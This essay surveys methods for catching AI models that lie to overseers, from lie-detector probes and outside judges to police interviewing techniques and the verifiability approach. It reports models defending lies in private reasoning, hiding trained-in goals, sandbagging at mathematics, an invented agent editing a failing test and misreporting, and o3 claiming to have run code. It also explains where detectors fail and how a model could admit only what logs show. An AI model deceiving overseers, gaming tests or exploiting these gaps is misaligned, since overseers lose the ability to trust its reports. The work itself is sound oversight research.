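A model can also work out how to defend a lie in reasoning that the questioner never sees. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) instructed OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to lie and then questioned it about the lies. Without being told to, it reaffirmed them more than 80% of the time, and more than 90% of the time when it could reason privately first. In one example, the model wrote in its private reasoning that an answer was inaccurate and that it would defend the answer anyway.

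An overseer can keep a model from drafting its answer first by requiring an immediate yes or no. This is probably the closest equivalent to imposing cognitive load on a person, but it helps only if it hinders lying more than honesty. A model that needs to reason to recall what it did could give an honest but wrong answer.

Questioning copies of a model separately looks more promising. Police interview suspects separately to compare their accounts, but the suspects have often agreed on a story beforehand. An overseer can give several copies the same record and prevent each from seeing the others' answers. Unanticipated questions are well suited to this method because the copies cannot confer about details the record leaves out.

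The copies share their training, though, so they may independently invent the same excuse. Even models from different developers have similar gaps in their knowledge. When EleutherAI, an AI research group, put trivia questions to two models, one failed about 23% of the time overall, but about 96% of the time on questions the other couldn't answer. Agreement between copies of one model is therefore weak evidence that their story is true. Contradictions are more informative, but honest copies will sometimes disagree too, because models generate text partly at random. To interpret a contradiction, an overseer would need to know how often copies disagree about undisputed events.

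Overseers can also restart a conversation from the same point as many times as they like. Each time, the model has no record of the questions that followed that point, whereas a human suspect remembers every question so far and may work out what the interviewer is trying to find out.

### Unrelated questions

Pacchiardi and colleagues built a lie detector on this ability. They took a conversation that might contain a lie and asked 48 yes-or-no follow-up questions, resetting the conversation after each answer. Of these, 24 were about lying (for example, whether it sometimes feels good to lie), ten were simple questions of fact, and 14 had no right answer, such as a request to choose randomly between yes and no. They then used a formula to combine the answers into a probability that the original statement was a lie.

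The researchers needed only a difference in the pattern of answers between models that had just lied and models that had not, so it didn't matter that no individual answer could be trusted. Asking directly was useless, because GPT-3.5 never admitted a lie when asked "Did you just lie?"

The researchers fitted the formula to GPT-3.5's answers after it had lied or told the truth on instruction. The formula achieved an AUROC above 0.99 on topics it had not been fitted to. In role-plays that gave the model a reason to lie without telling it to, such as selling an unhealthy breed of dog, the AUROC was 0.76. It fell to 0.42, worse than chance, when the falsehood came from agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion. Using the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" instead of its answers raised the 0.42 to 0.74.

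The detector's scores closely tracked how likely the model was to lie in its next answers. It could therefore raise a false alarm about a model that had been told to lie but had not yet done so. It could also miss an earlier lie if the model had since been told to answer truthfully. This suggests that the detector detects a readiness to lie, which is useful to an overseer but doesn't show whether a particular report is true.

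### Reading the model when it answers "did you lie?"

Cooney and colleagues developed a lie detector called the Did-You-Lie probe. When a model is asked directly whether it lied, the probe reads the model's activations at the point where it answers yes or no, and ignores the wording of the answer. To train the probe, they told models to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. They asked the models which country a famous city is in, then whether they had lied. Because the models admitted some lies and denied others, the probe could not succeed just by learning which word the model had chosen.

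Rewording the question made little difference. Asking whether the model had lied gave a median balanced accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.79 for asking whether it had been honest or whether its answer was truthful.

They tested this probe against three other detectors. The first was an updated version of the unrelated-questions method that uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The second was an older probe, originally from Apollo Research, which reads activations across the model's statement and needs no follow-up question. The third was a language model that read the whole exchange, including the chain of thought, and rated how likely it was that the model had lied.

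The first test covered 31 publicly available models, from 2 billion to about 1 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Prompts told them to lie or be honest about trivia questions they had answered correctly under neutral conditions. Half the lying prompts also told the model to stick to its story if challenged. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

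A model told to lie may differ from one that learned during training to hide something, and overseers worry more about the second. Cooney and colleagues therefore made 13 model organisms from two Qwen models. Some secretly avoided helping with requests that might increase animal suffering, fabricated citations or promoted themselves over rival models. Others deliberately did badly on mathematics questions in English or held a hidden belief about the user's gender. When asked, all 13 denied the behaviour or belief they were hiding.

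The researchers checked in two ways that these denials were lies. They kept only runs in which the chain of thought showed the hidden belief, and they tested two of the model families on new tasks where the belief would matter. For example, when asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, a model that secretly believed its user was female chose the feminine form of the verb. The gender models acted on their belief in 60% of such tasks for the older Qwen version and 78% for the newer one. On 94% of new problems, the mathematics models reasoned about underperforming.

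The three detectors that don't read the chain of thought did much worse on these models. The table gives median results.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained-in lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

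Part of the loss comes from the threshold. The Apollo probe still gave a lie a higher score than an honest answer about 75% of the time, but its yes-or-no verdicts were almost useless. The researchers had set the threshold so that each detector would flag 1% of ordinary answers, which turned out to be a poor setting for the trained models. To choose a better threshold, an overseer would need known lies from the suspected model, and these are hard to get. Thresholds had caused problems before. When Cooney and colleagues corrected a discrepancy in the code for the original Apollo probe, the share of lies it caught in one test fell from 96% to 73%.

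Training explains only part of the poor results. The researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model written instructions to keep the gender secret, so that it told the same lies without the training. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still performed at about chance, so they evidently work poorly on this sort of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the instructed model, which suggests that training caused its decline.

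The judge that read the chain of thought kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the setup made its task easier. Cooney and colleagues had trained the organisms on examples that reasoned openly about the secret, then discarded runs whose reasoning didn't reveal it, so the judge could often read an admission in the runs that remained. The same judge scored only 0.53 on prompted lies by Llama 3.3 70B, an older model that doesn't write out its reasoning in this way. Its success with the organisms is therefore weak evidence that it would catch a model that keeps its secret out of its reasoning.

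No one in this study trained a model to evade the detectors, so real performance could be even lower. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful alongside other checks.

### When an honest model confesses

Direct questions can also produce false admissions. Cooney and colleagues asked the standard version of Llama 3.3 70B about hidden goals, deliberate underperformance and other bad traits that nobody had trained into it. Across three sets of questions, it falsely confessed 17–27% of the time.

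Its answers depended on small differences in wording. It said yes when asked whether it had a "hidden objective" and no when asked whether it had a "secret objective". A version of Llama that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden objective gave the same two answers, so an overseer could not have used those questions to tell which model had the objective.

Other models falsely confess less often. On one of the question sets, two Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time, compared with 17.5–20% for Llama. An overseer can measure this rate by questioning a model known not to have the trait, and should do so before treating a confession as evidence. The rate also matters to researchers, many of whom have built their model organisms on Llama 3.3 70B. If a model can't report its own traits accurately, a detector may appear to fail because the model lacks self-knowledge.

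### Asking the model or asking an outside judge

In July 2026, a contest called Aletheia's Quest gave 19 teams a month to build better lie detectors. The organisers, Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric, supplied some standard methods for the teams to beat and models from the Qwen, Gemma and Nemotron families, including some trained to lie in different styles. EleutherAI led for most of the month, but another team overtook it on the final day. EleutherAI published the following average scores on the contest's validation data.

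| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model evaluates its own answer | 0.513 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.565 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.567 |
| Outside judge | 0.758 |
| EleutherAI's improved judge | 0.926 |

Asking the suspect model about its own answer therefore worked about as well as tossing a coin. A separate judge model did far better, even though it had only 9 billion parameters and the suspects had 27 to 120 billion.

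However, its average combines very different results from two datasets. The standard judge scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on one, which left little room for improvement, and between 0.53 and 0.61 on the other. EleutherAI made most of its gains on the harder dataset, where its version scored between 0.86 and 0.92.

EleutherAI achieved this by dividing the judge's work into steps. The judge first answered the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply. It then rewrote the reply as a list of factual claims, without the hedging and emphasis. Finally, it decided twice whether the reply was honest or deceptive, with the order of the options reversed the second time to cancel any preference for whichever came first.

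This method mainly checks facts. It catches a lie about the capital of Wyoming because the judge knows the capital and can assume that the suspect knows it too. EleutherAI demonstrated the role of this assumption with 120 trivia questions, half of which a Gemma model always answered correctly and half of which it always got wrong. The researchers paired every question with the same reply, in which the model says it doesn't know. The reply was false for the questions Gemma could answer, but its wording gave no clue as to which those were. Three judges still achieved AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, apparently by using their own knowledge to estimate Gemma's.

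That shortcut doesn't help with most justification requests, because a judge can't use general knowledge to work out whether an agent ran its tests or has a hidden goal. When EleutherAI tried denials about the model itself that had no outside factual answer, the judges performed at chance. The contest results are good evidence that one model can help check another's factual claims, but much weaker evidence that it can help judge the other's account of its own conduct.

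EleutherAI also tried having models judge their own conversations as though another model had produced them, the reframing that had helped with censored Qwen models. It was highly effective for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model but not for Gemma or Nemotron, so overseers should test it on their own model before relying on it.

### Follow-up questions that need no answer

Hollinsworth and colleagues also used follow-up questions, but they wrote the answers themselves. After an agent's action, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and the reply "No." They then changed the reply to "Yes." and compared the probe's scores for the two versions. The question serves only to produce activations that the probe can read. The model never answers it, so it has no opportunity to choose a persuasive answer.

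The choice of question made a large difference for small models but usually a small one for large models. In one set of simulated office and banking tasks, changing the question moved the AUROC by up to 0.33 for a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters, but by at most 0.06 for Qwen models with 9 billion or more. Specific questions tended to work best. Asking about "a hidden side task" gave the highest score in 29 of 36 combinations of model and probe, and in 11 of 12 in a second set of tasks with longer runs. The researchers knew to ask about a side task because they had instructed the agents to pursue one, but an overseer usually won't know what to ask about.

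The probabilities a model assigns to "Yes" and "No" can help detect lies about as well as a probe can. Before a model produces a word, it assigns a probability to each word that could come next. It might answer "Yes" to "Did you respond truthfully?" after both an honest denial and a lie, but with a probability of 99% in one case and 80% in the other. Across eight model organisms with hidden goals, this measure had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the researchers' most elaborate probe. Self-evaluation in Aletheia's Quest, which used only what the model wrote, scored far lower, at 0.513. The models and lies also differed, so the measure alone can't explain the gap. Still, overseers who can see these probabilities have good reason to record them along with the answer.

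Seven of the eight organisms came from Cooney and colleagues, which allows a comparison with the Did-You-Lie probe. On those seven, the newer probe had a median AUROC of 0.94 and the older one 0.75. But in this comparison the newer probe read the model's denial directly, with no follow-up question. Its advantage came from a more complex design and other differences, such as much larger and more varied training data, so the result doesn't show that follow-up questions are necessary.

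The timing of the question also matters. With a follow-up question, the newer probe had an AUROC of only 0.63 on the organism that underperforms at mathematics. This rose to 0.93 when the researchers had the model display its hidden behaviour before asking about it. Scores rose for all eight organisms, although some gains were small enough to be due to chance. The model may not have represented the goal as its own until it had just acted on it. This is a reason for overseers to ask soon after the conduct in question rather than in a general interview before deployment.

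Even with a well-timed question, an auditor can miss a goal that is active only in certain settings. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to steer customers towards a fictional cloud company, but only when its instructions identified the user as a business customer. In that setting, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials while wrongly flagging 2% of honest ones. When the instructions identified the user as a free-tier customer, the model still denied the goal, but the probe caught only 2% of the denials. The researchers suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when it is serving free-tier users.

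## Questioning a model about facts the overseer already knows

An overseer who already knows part of what a model did can compare its answers with those facts, without judging from its words or activations whether it is lying. Police interviewers do this with a technique called the strategic use of evidence (SUE), in which they question a suspect about things they already know and reveal that knowledge only later.

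SUE relies on guilty and innocent suspects having different worries. As Vrij and colleagues explain, a liar tries to keep the interviewer from learning the facts that would expose the lie, whereas an innocent suspect fears that the interviewer won't learn or believe the truth. Guilty suspects therefore tend to leave incriminating facts out of an open account and deny them when asked directly, while innocent suspects tend to volunteer the same facts.

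A guilty suspect who doesn't know what the interviewer has found can't tell which denials are safe. *Police officers' use of evidence to elicit admissions* warns that showing the evidence at the start gives a guilty suspect the chance to construct a story that fits it. An innocent suspect's story will usually fit too, so the evidence no longer helps the interviewer tell the two apart.

### From an open account to precise evidence

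Suppose a security camera has recorded a suspect collecting a package from a deposit box at a railway station. The interviewer first asks the suspect to describe the day in their own words and doesn't interrupt. The interviewer then asks questions that cover the evidence without revealing it, such as whether the suspect went near the station or picked anything up for somebody else. These questions also make later excuses harder, because a suspect who denies going near the station can't easily explain afterwards that they were fetching a parcel for a friend.

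The interviewer discloses the evidence only after this, and does so in steps. The Evidence Framing Matrix sorts ways to present a piece of evidence by how strong a source the interviewer names and how precise the claim is. In the weakest framing, the interviewer mentions having information that the suspect recently visited the station, while in the strongest, the interviewer cites the camera footage and gives the floor, date and time. Vrij and colleagues report that moving from the weakest framing to the strongest was the most successful way to bring out differences between liars and truth tellers.

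A statement-evidence inconsistency is a conflict between the suspect's account and the evidence, such as when the suspect denies visiting the station but footage shows them there. A within-statement inconsistency is a conflict between parts of the suspect's own account, such as when the suspect denies the visit and then, on hearing about the footage, remembers passing through. Li, Granhag and colleagues (2026) note in *Using Large Language Model Based AI Suspects* that liars change their stories less often than they contradict the evidence, because many stick to what they first said.

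A suspect whose story never changes may still be lying. *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* (Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, 2016) describes earlier experiments in which liars were at least as consistent as truth tellers across repeated interviews. The liars seem to have repeated a prepared story, while the truth tellers tried to recall the event afresh each time and made small errors. An interviewer can check a suspect's story more reliably against outside evidence than against the suspect's earlier versions of it.

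### What the experiments found

*Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews* (Hartwig, Granhag and Strömwall, 2006) reports the original training experiment, in which 82 police trainees questioned 82 mock suspects, some lying and some telling the truth. Trainees who had learned to use the evidence strategically judged 85.4% of their suspects correctly, compared with 56.1% for the untrained group. *Scientific Interrogation* (2025) still cites the 85.4% result in support of the technique. If each group was equally accurate with liars and truth tellers, a verdict of "truthful" had a likelihood ratio of about 5.8 from a trained interviewer and 1.3 from an untrained one.

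Later reviews compared how often liars and truth tellers contradict the evidence. A 2014 meta-analysis of eight studies found that liars did so more, by 1.06 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 1.43). If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.77.

*A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (Oleszkiewicz and Watson, 2021) updated that work and added studies of gradual disclosure. Both late and gradual disclosure drew more contradictions from guilty suspects than early disclosure. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) lists the newer review's effect size as 1.72, with an interval from 1.18 to 2.25. But Oleszkiewicz and Watson found signs that small studies had inflated some effects, and urged considerable caution about how large the effects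 are.

Brennen and Magnussen consider SUE by far the most promising method that relies on human interviewers. Most other methods look for features that are slightly more common in lies, and these features are weak evidence about any single statement. SUE instead aims to produce a contradiction that anybody can check.

Even so, few studies have tested the technique, and Vrij and colleagues point out that most come from the laboratories of Granhag and Hartwig, who developed it. The studies typically use mock crimes, in which some participants break a rule and others do something similar but legal. Innocent participants sometimes contradict the evidence too, so Brennen and Magnussen advise interviewers to treat a contradiction as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of guilt. Interviewers also need reliable evidence from an independent source, since a mistaken record would make an honest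 answer look false.

Li and colleagues tested whether interviewers could learn the technique by practising on AI suspects. They divided 78 members of the public in China into three groups. One group received instruction in SUE, another received the same instruction and also questioned two AI suspects, and the third received no training. Each interviewer then questioned a person playing a lying or truthful suspect.

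| Training | Overall accuracy | Liars judged correctly | Truth tellers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 69% | 23% |
| Instruction | 61.5% | 77% | 46% |
| Instruction and AI practice | 88.5% | 77% | 100% |

Nearly all the improvement came from believing honest suspects. Untrained interviewers disbelieved 10 of the 13 truth tellers they met, while those who had practised disbelieved none. With so few suspects, the difference between interviewers who had practised and those who had only received instruction fell just short of statistical significance. Those who had practised did not use the matrix more, so it isn't clear why they did better.

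The AI suspects offer little evidence about how lying models behave, because Li and colleagues scripted their behaviour. They told OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to omit or deny incriminating facts until the interviewer cited strong evidence, and then to admit them. In a validation test, one suspect made only 19 of the 32 admissions its instructions required.

### An agent that edited a test

In this invented example, a developer asks an agent to correct the totals in an invoicing program. After the agent's changes, one test still fails because it expects a total of 19.99 and the program produces 20.00. The agent changes the test to expect 20.00, reruns the tests and reports that all 64 pass. The session log records the edit. The overseer wants to know whether the agent will report changing the test and, since the old value might have been wrong, why it did so.

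If the overseer asks "Why should we trust this result?", the agent that edited the tests can truthfully answer that all 64 pass. An agent that had left the tests alone would say the same, so the answer has a likelihood ratio near 1 and does not reveal the edit.

Asking "Did you edit the tests?" right away gets a more definite answer. If the agent says no, the log shows that the answer is false, though the agent may have lost its record of the edit. If it says yes, the overseer learns that it will admit the edit when asked. But the overseer can no longer find out in that conversation whether the agent would have mentioned the edit unprompted, and the question also signals to the agent that the change needs a good reason.

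An open request, such as "Describe each change you made and why", lets the agent choose whether to mention the edit. Mentioning it is good evidence of candour, because an agent that wanted to hide the edit would be less likely to bring it up. If the agent omits it, that is weaker evidence of dishonesty, because the agent may just have been brief. The overseer can then ask which files the agent changed, how it dealt with each failing test, and whether any other program altered the files. If the agent says it changed only the invoicing program, it has contradicted the log after a fair chance to correct the omission.

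The overseer can now disclose the evidence in steps, starting with the vague claim from a weak source and ending with the precise claim from a strong one.

| | Vague claim | Precise claim |
|---|---|---|
| Weak source | "We have information that a test changed during your session." | "We have information that the expected total changed from 19.99 to 20.00." |
| Strong source | "The session log shows that you changed a test." | "The session log shows that you changed the expected total from 19.99 to 20.00." |

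Suppose the agent first suggests that a formatting tool altered the file, then says it corrected an outdated value once the overseer quotes the log. At each step it has admitted only what it could no longer deny, so its final explanation deserves little weight. If the agent instead responds to the overseer's vaguest claim by describing the whole edit and the reason for it, it looks careless rather than evasive.

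The log already showed whether the agent made the edit, so the questions test how candid the agent is. Its answers may help the overseer decide how much to believe it about things nobody can check. They are only a rough guide, though, because Africa and Pfau's training experiments suggest that a single false self-report is weak evidence about a model's honesty elsewhere.

### What changes when the suspect is a model

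Overseers often have a complete log of an agent's actions, as AISI did when it asked models about their cheating, whereas police almost never have a full record of what a suspect did. Brennen and Magnussen describe SUE as labour-intensive and best suited to a few suspects at a time, but an overseer with complete logs could use software to write the questions and put them to thousands of agents.

Complete logs can also undermine the technique, because a model may infer that they exist. It could then admit everything the logs show and lie only about what they leave out, such as whether it knew that the original test was right. Its accurate answers about the edit would be weak evidence that it was telling the truth about its reasons.

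The overseer may learn more from evidence the model doesn't expect anyone to have, such as another system's records. A chain of thought can also help if the model doesn't assume people read it, as in Zhang's case of the removed test.

Overseers can also run a comparison that police cannot. They can show one copy of the model the evidence at the start and ask another for an open-ended account before showing it the evidence. If the copies give different accounts over many such trials, the model is probably fitting its account to the evidence.

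People do badly when they question models without such evidence. In *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) ran a detective game at an Italian science festival. Each player questioned two agents, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, about a fictional crime. One agent was told to tell the truth and the other was allowed to deceive. Players could ask each agent up to four questions before deciding which one to shut off. They shut off the deceptive agent in 235 of 415 completed games (56.6%), where guessing would give 50%.

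| Strategy | Share of games | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accusing an agent directly | 37.1% | 50.6% | 60.2% |
| Citing facts from the scenario | 42.9% | 52.8% | 59.5% |

These are correlations, because the players chose their own questions. Candussio and colleagues suggest that players who made accusations may already have settled on a culprit, and that an accusation gives the agent an opening for a convincing denial. Players who were struggling may also have been more likely to accuse. If accusations made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. The figure for citing facts is about 17%.

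The result for scenario facts doesn't test SUE, because both agents knew the shared facts of the case and players who cited them had no hidden evidence to catch a false answer. The players could have learned more from how the agents spoke. The deceptive agent hedged more and asked the player about three times as many questions, and a simple statistical model using features like these identified the deceptive agent 75.6% of the time.

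### Bluffing about evidence

An interviewer without enough evidence may be tempted to invent some. In *VirtualCrime*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in effect tested how such a bluff affects a model. They had eight models play criminals in a text simulation, then showed each model the log of its own actions and asked it multiple-choice questions. The first question was whether the model had produced all, some or none of three actions from the log.

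Every model saw its log, so only the researchers' claims about it varied. In some versions, they said that a user had carried out the plan in the real world. In others, they added that they had surveillance data and other evidence of this. Sometimes they said that responsibility would depend on whether the model or the user had formed the plan. No real crime had taken place, so the claims about a user and surveillance data were false.

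Six of the eight models acknowledged all three logged actions in 88–100% of runs, whatever the researchers claimed, so the bluff could barely increase that rate. But when the researchers made all their claims together, the acknowledgement rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 87.5% to 6.2%, and its refusal rate rose from 4.5% to 73.2%. The claim about responsibility alone lowered its acknowledgement rate by 52.7 percentage points.

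A refusal to answer is weak evidence that a model is hiding something. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused in 91.8% of runs even without the added claims, and it refused whether the log was its own or another model's.

The models also differed in how often they rated the bluff credible. DeepSeek-R1 rated the story about a real user credible in 94.5% of runs when the researchers claimed to have evidence, but GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two Claude models almost never did. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max rated it credible in 84.0% of runs, but in only 7.5% when responsibility was also at stake. Because every model saw its log at the start, Tang and colleagues' experiment can't show whether any of them would have volunteered the same facts in an open account.

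A bluff can also lead a model to admit to something it didn't do. An agent working from a summary of a long session may have no record of a step, so if the overseer says the log shows an edit, the agent has some reason to trust the log over its own account. In Cooney and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 70B confessed falsely even when no one claimed to have evidence against it. An overseer who bluffs should expect more false admissions, which would make any admission weaker evidence of wrongdoing.

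Research on people supports the concern about pressure, though it doesn't isolate bluffing. Meissner, Redlich and colleagues (2014), in *Accusatorial and information-gathering interrogation methods*, found that accusatorial questioning produced more true confessions than direct questioning, but also more false ones. A false confession can also lead investigators to discount better evidence. Masip and colleagues describe a 2000 murder case in Michigan in which two teenagers confessed and later said that police had coerced them. Because of the confessions, the authorities did not take seriously the witnesses who placed the teenagers at a party miles away. The teenagers spent more than six months in prison before the real killer confessed.

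Bluffing may also teach models to distrust what overseers tell them. Models already have some reason for distrust, because people often lie to them in tests and, as Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out, control what they see and remember. This is an argument about incentives, and the disbelief that Tang and colleagues recorded doesn't confirm it, because the models that doubted the story were right to doubt it. If models did learn such distrust, SUE would become less useful. A model that doubts a genuine log entry might honestly keep denying what it shows, and the overseer could mistake that denial for a lie.

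Redwood Research's proposals leave room for some deceptive tests. In one, AI companies would choose a phrase, always tell the truth when it appears, and block outside users from including it in their messages. An overseer could use the phrase when presenting a real log entry, as long as nobody had ever used it in a bluff.

SUE doesn't require any false statements. All four versions of the evidence in the invoice example are true, and the overseer only delays giving the details. An overseer who has no log of an action can ask for an open-ended account of it without pretending to have a log.

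## Asking for claims that can be checked

An overseer who has no record of an event can still ask for an account that somebody could confirm. Psychologists developed the verifiability approach (VA) for this situation. It judges an account by how many of its details an investigator could check. As Brennen and Magnussen point out, a suspect who says she was on the number 25 bus during a burglary gives the police more to check than one who says she was alone in her kitchen.

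The approach relies on a dilemma that liars face. They want to give many details because they think a detailed story sounds true, but a false detail can expose them if anyone checks it. According to *Digging Further Into the Speech of Liars* (Nahari and Nisin, 2019), liars resolve this dilemma by adding details that nobody can check.

According to Vrij and colleagues, a detail is checkable if the speaker acted with a named person, if a named person saw it happen, if a camera recorded it, or if it left a trace such as a phone call or a receipt. A mention of "a friend" falls in between. Nahari and Nisin note that police can trace the friend, but only after asking who it is, which gives a liar time to think of somebody. They expect liars to prefer such vague references to full names, but had not tested this when they wrote.

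If an AI agent says "I ran all 64 tests on the final version," an overseer can find out whether that is true, but "I checked the code thoroughly" gives the overseer nothing to verify.

### How much the count reveals

*Exploiting Liars' Verbal Strategies by Examining the Verifiability of Details* (Nahari, Vrij and Fisher, 2014) reports an early experiment in which 38 people wrote truthful or false accounts of what they had done in a recent half-hour. The liars gave fewer checkable details than the truth tellers but just as many uncheckable ones.

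*The Verifiability Approach*, by Palena, Caso and colleagues, later pooled 20 comparisons involving 1,532 people. Vrij and colleagues count 14 studies behind those comparisons. On average, truth tellers gave more checkable details than liars, by 0.42 standard deviations. If both groups' counts follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen truth teller gives more checkable details than a randomly chosen liar about 62% of the time.

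The difference grows to 0.80 standard deviations, or about 71% of such pairs, when interviewers use the Information Protocol, which asks people to include, where possible, details the investigator can check. With a cut-off halfway between the two averages, a high count then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. The pooled difference of 0.42, which covers comparisons with and without the protocol, gives a ratio of about 1.4. If an overseer was 90% confident in an account, a high count would raise that to about 94% at the higher ratio and 93% at the lower one.

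Another meta-analysis, *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach*, found a similar overall difference of 0.49 across 28 comparisons. Liars included fewer checkable details than truth tellers, but there was no evidence that they included more uncheckable ones, so part of the original theory appears to be wrong.

Brennen and Magnussen think the method is not ready for police work. Most of the studies were too small, the method's inventors co-wrote many of those with the largest effects, and nobody had shown that it works outside the laboratory.

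### When liars know the method

*The verifiability approach* (Nahari, Vrij and Fisher, 2014) found that lies were easier to detect when people were told in advance that someone would examine whether their statements were checkable, even though knowing how a lie detection method works usually helps suspects beat it. The study gave this warning to half of its 44 mock criminals and 43 innocent people. It led truth tellers to add checkable details but had no such effect on liars.

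Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues (2021), in *The verifiability approach to deception detection*, repeated the warned half of that experiment without the method's inventors. On a campus in Amsterdam, 34 people stole and copied an exam while 38 others went about their normal business. All 72 then wrote a statement claiming innocence. Truth tellers gave an average of 7.2 checkable details and liars 3.8, a difference of 0.50 standard deviations, less than half the original 1.14. Truth tellers had 15 minutes on campus instead of the original 30, which may have left them with less to report.

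Counting all details, checkable or not, worked better. The total separated truth tellers from liars by 0.80 standard deviations in Amsterdam and by 1.56 in the original data. Verschuere and colleagues therefore question whether coding each detail as checkable or uncheckable is worth the effort. Fewer than half of their participants thought anyone was likely to check, so the experiment may understate the effect of a credible threat of checking.

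A more recent study found a much larger effect. In *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach*, Ribatti, Lanciano and Curci (2026) asked 410 people in Italy to write to a doctor for a sick-leave certificate. Half had previously had COVID-19, and the others had to pretend. About half of each group received a warning that someone might verify their details.

| Group | All details | Checkable details |
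|---|---|---|
| Honest, no warning | 19.02 | 4.66 |
| Honest, warned | 25.33 | 10.96 |
| Malingerers, no warning | 9.06 | 2.37 |
| Malingerers, warned | 14.94 | 2.32 |

The warning made the malingerers write more without giving the doctor anything more to check. Among warned participants, the gap between honest people and malingerers was about four standard deviations, five times the average for the Information Protocol. The gap could be smaller in practice, because the honest group had real tests and prescriptions to mention and the malingerers had no reward for succeeding.

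The researchers counted checkable details but never checked them, so inventing a doctor's appointment would have raised a malingerer's score. Ribatti and colleagues acknowledge that malingerers in an earlier study did respond to the warning by fabricating checkable details. The method is safe against this only if liars believe somebody will check.

### Why silence can count as evidence

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a model in which a seller knows a product's quality and can either prove it or stay silent, but can't forge proof. Asking for evidence is therefore more useful than asking for reassurance, which any seller can give whatever the product's quality. Buyers can treat silence as a bad sign, since the seller of a good product would have shown the proof.

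Suppose an overseer is assessing agents that complete 90%, 60% or 30% of their tasks correctly, and the three kinds are equally common. Each agent has a record of its performance, knows what the record shows, and wants the highest rating it can get.

If all the agents stay silent, the overseer expects the average, 60%. The 90% agents can do better by showing their records. The remaining silent agents then average only 45%, so the 60% agents gain by showing theirs too. Only the 30% agents are left silent, so the overseer can rate any silent agent at 30% and knows the quality of every agent. Economists call this process unravelling.

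Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the process can stop early if the audience doesn't know whether the evidence exists. Suppose that half the agents of each kind have no record. The 90% and 60% agents with records still show them, but the 30% agents with records can now pass for agents without one by staying silent. Three-quarters of the silent agents have no record and average 60%, while the other quarter are hiding a 30% record. The overseer should therefore expect 52.5% from a silent agent, so a 30% agent gains 22.5 points by hiding its record.

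| Agents that have a record | Overseer's estimate for a silent agent |
|---|---|
| 100% | 30% |
| 95% | 34.1% |
| 50% | 52.5% |
| 20% | 57.7% |

Overseers can learn more from an agent's silence if they make sure that the evidence exists. If software logs every session, an agent can't plausibly claim that it has no record of its test results.

Proof also loses its value if checking it takes too much effort. Suppose agents can forge records, and the overseer accepts unchecked records at face value but rates an agent at zero after catching a forgery. A 30% agent that forges a 90% record gets an average rating of 90 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of records the overseer checks. That is higher than its honest rating of 30 unless the overseer checks at least two-thirds of the records. A harsher penalty would lower the share that needs checking, but only for agents that take penalties into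 account.

### Models that invent checkable details

The verifiability approach assumes that liars avoid statements that someone could disprove. Language models often make such statements anyway. In April 2025 the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code, although it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation, a user asked for a large prime number. The model gave a number that was divisible by 3 and said it had tested it. When the user pointed this out, the model blamed a copying error.

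Few people would tell a lie that anyone with a calculator could expose. Halstead and Westover describe similar behaviour in OpenAI's smaller o3-mini, which they asked to carry out an algorithm exactly as written and report the result. They say that models sometimes claim to have completed tasks beyond their abilities, and that o3-mini's chain of thought showed intentional deception.

A model that makes more claims can make both more correct claims and more false ones. The programmer Simon Willison quotes figures from OpenAI's tests, in which o3 scored 59% for accuracy on questions about people, compared with 47% for the older o1. o3 also made up answers more often, at a rate of 33% compared with 16%. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall. A judge who only counted specific claims would have preferred o3 without learning which of its answers to believe.

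Newer models still have this problem. The agents that Smyth and colleagues tested in 2026 often claimed to have done complete reviews when their own logs showed they had not.

A model may invent details without intending to deceive, because the good answers it learned from were full of specifics. The number of checkable details in an answer is a poor guide to the model's honesty. Overseers can still catch inventions by checking those details, and the more a model invents, the more chances they have to catch it.

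### Questioning AI personas

*PICON* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) automates this sort of checking for AI personas, which researchers use in place of human participants in surveys and simulations. It uses three techniques from a 1954 CIA report on the Hungarian secret police: asking follow-up questions that build on earlier answers, confronting the subject with outside facts, and repeating questions later.

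In each session, one model asks the persona ten background questions and 40 follow-ups. Another model picks out claims about institutions, places and other things that a web search can test. The questioner then looks for evidence and asks the persona to confirm that the search found the right thing. For example, if a persona says it teaches CS 161 at Berkeley, the questioner finds the course and asks whether that is the one it means. Finally, the questioner repeats the background questions.

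The long sequence exposes contradictions that no two answers would reveal. One persona gave its spouse's name, then said that a person of that name had died in 2004, then said the marriage took place in 2018.

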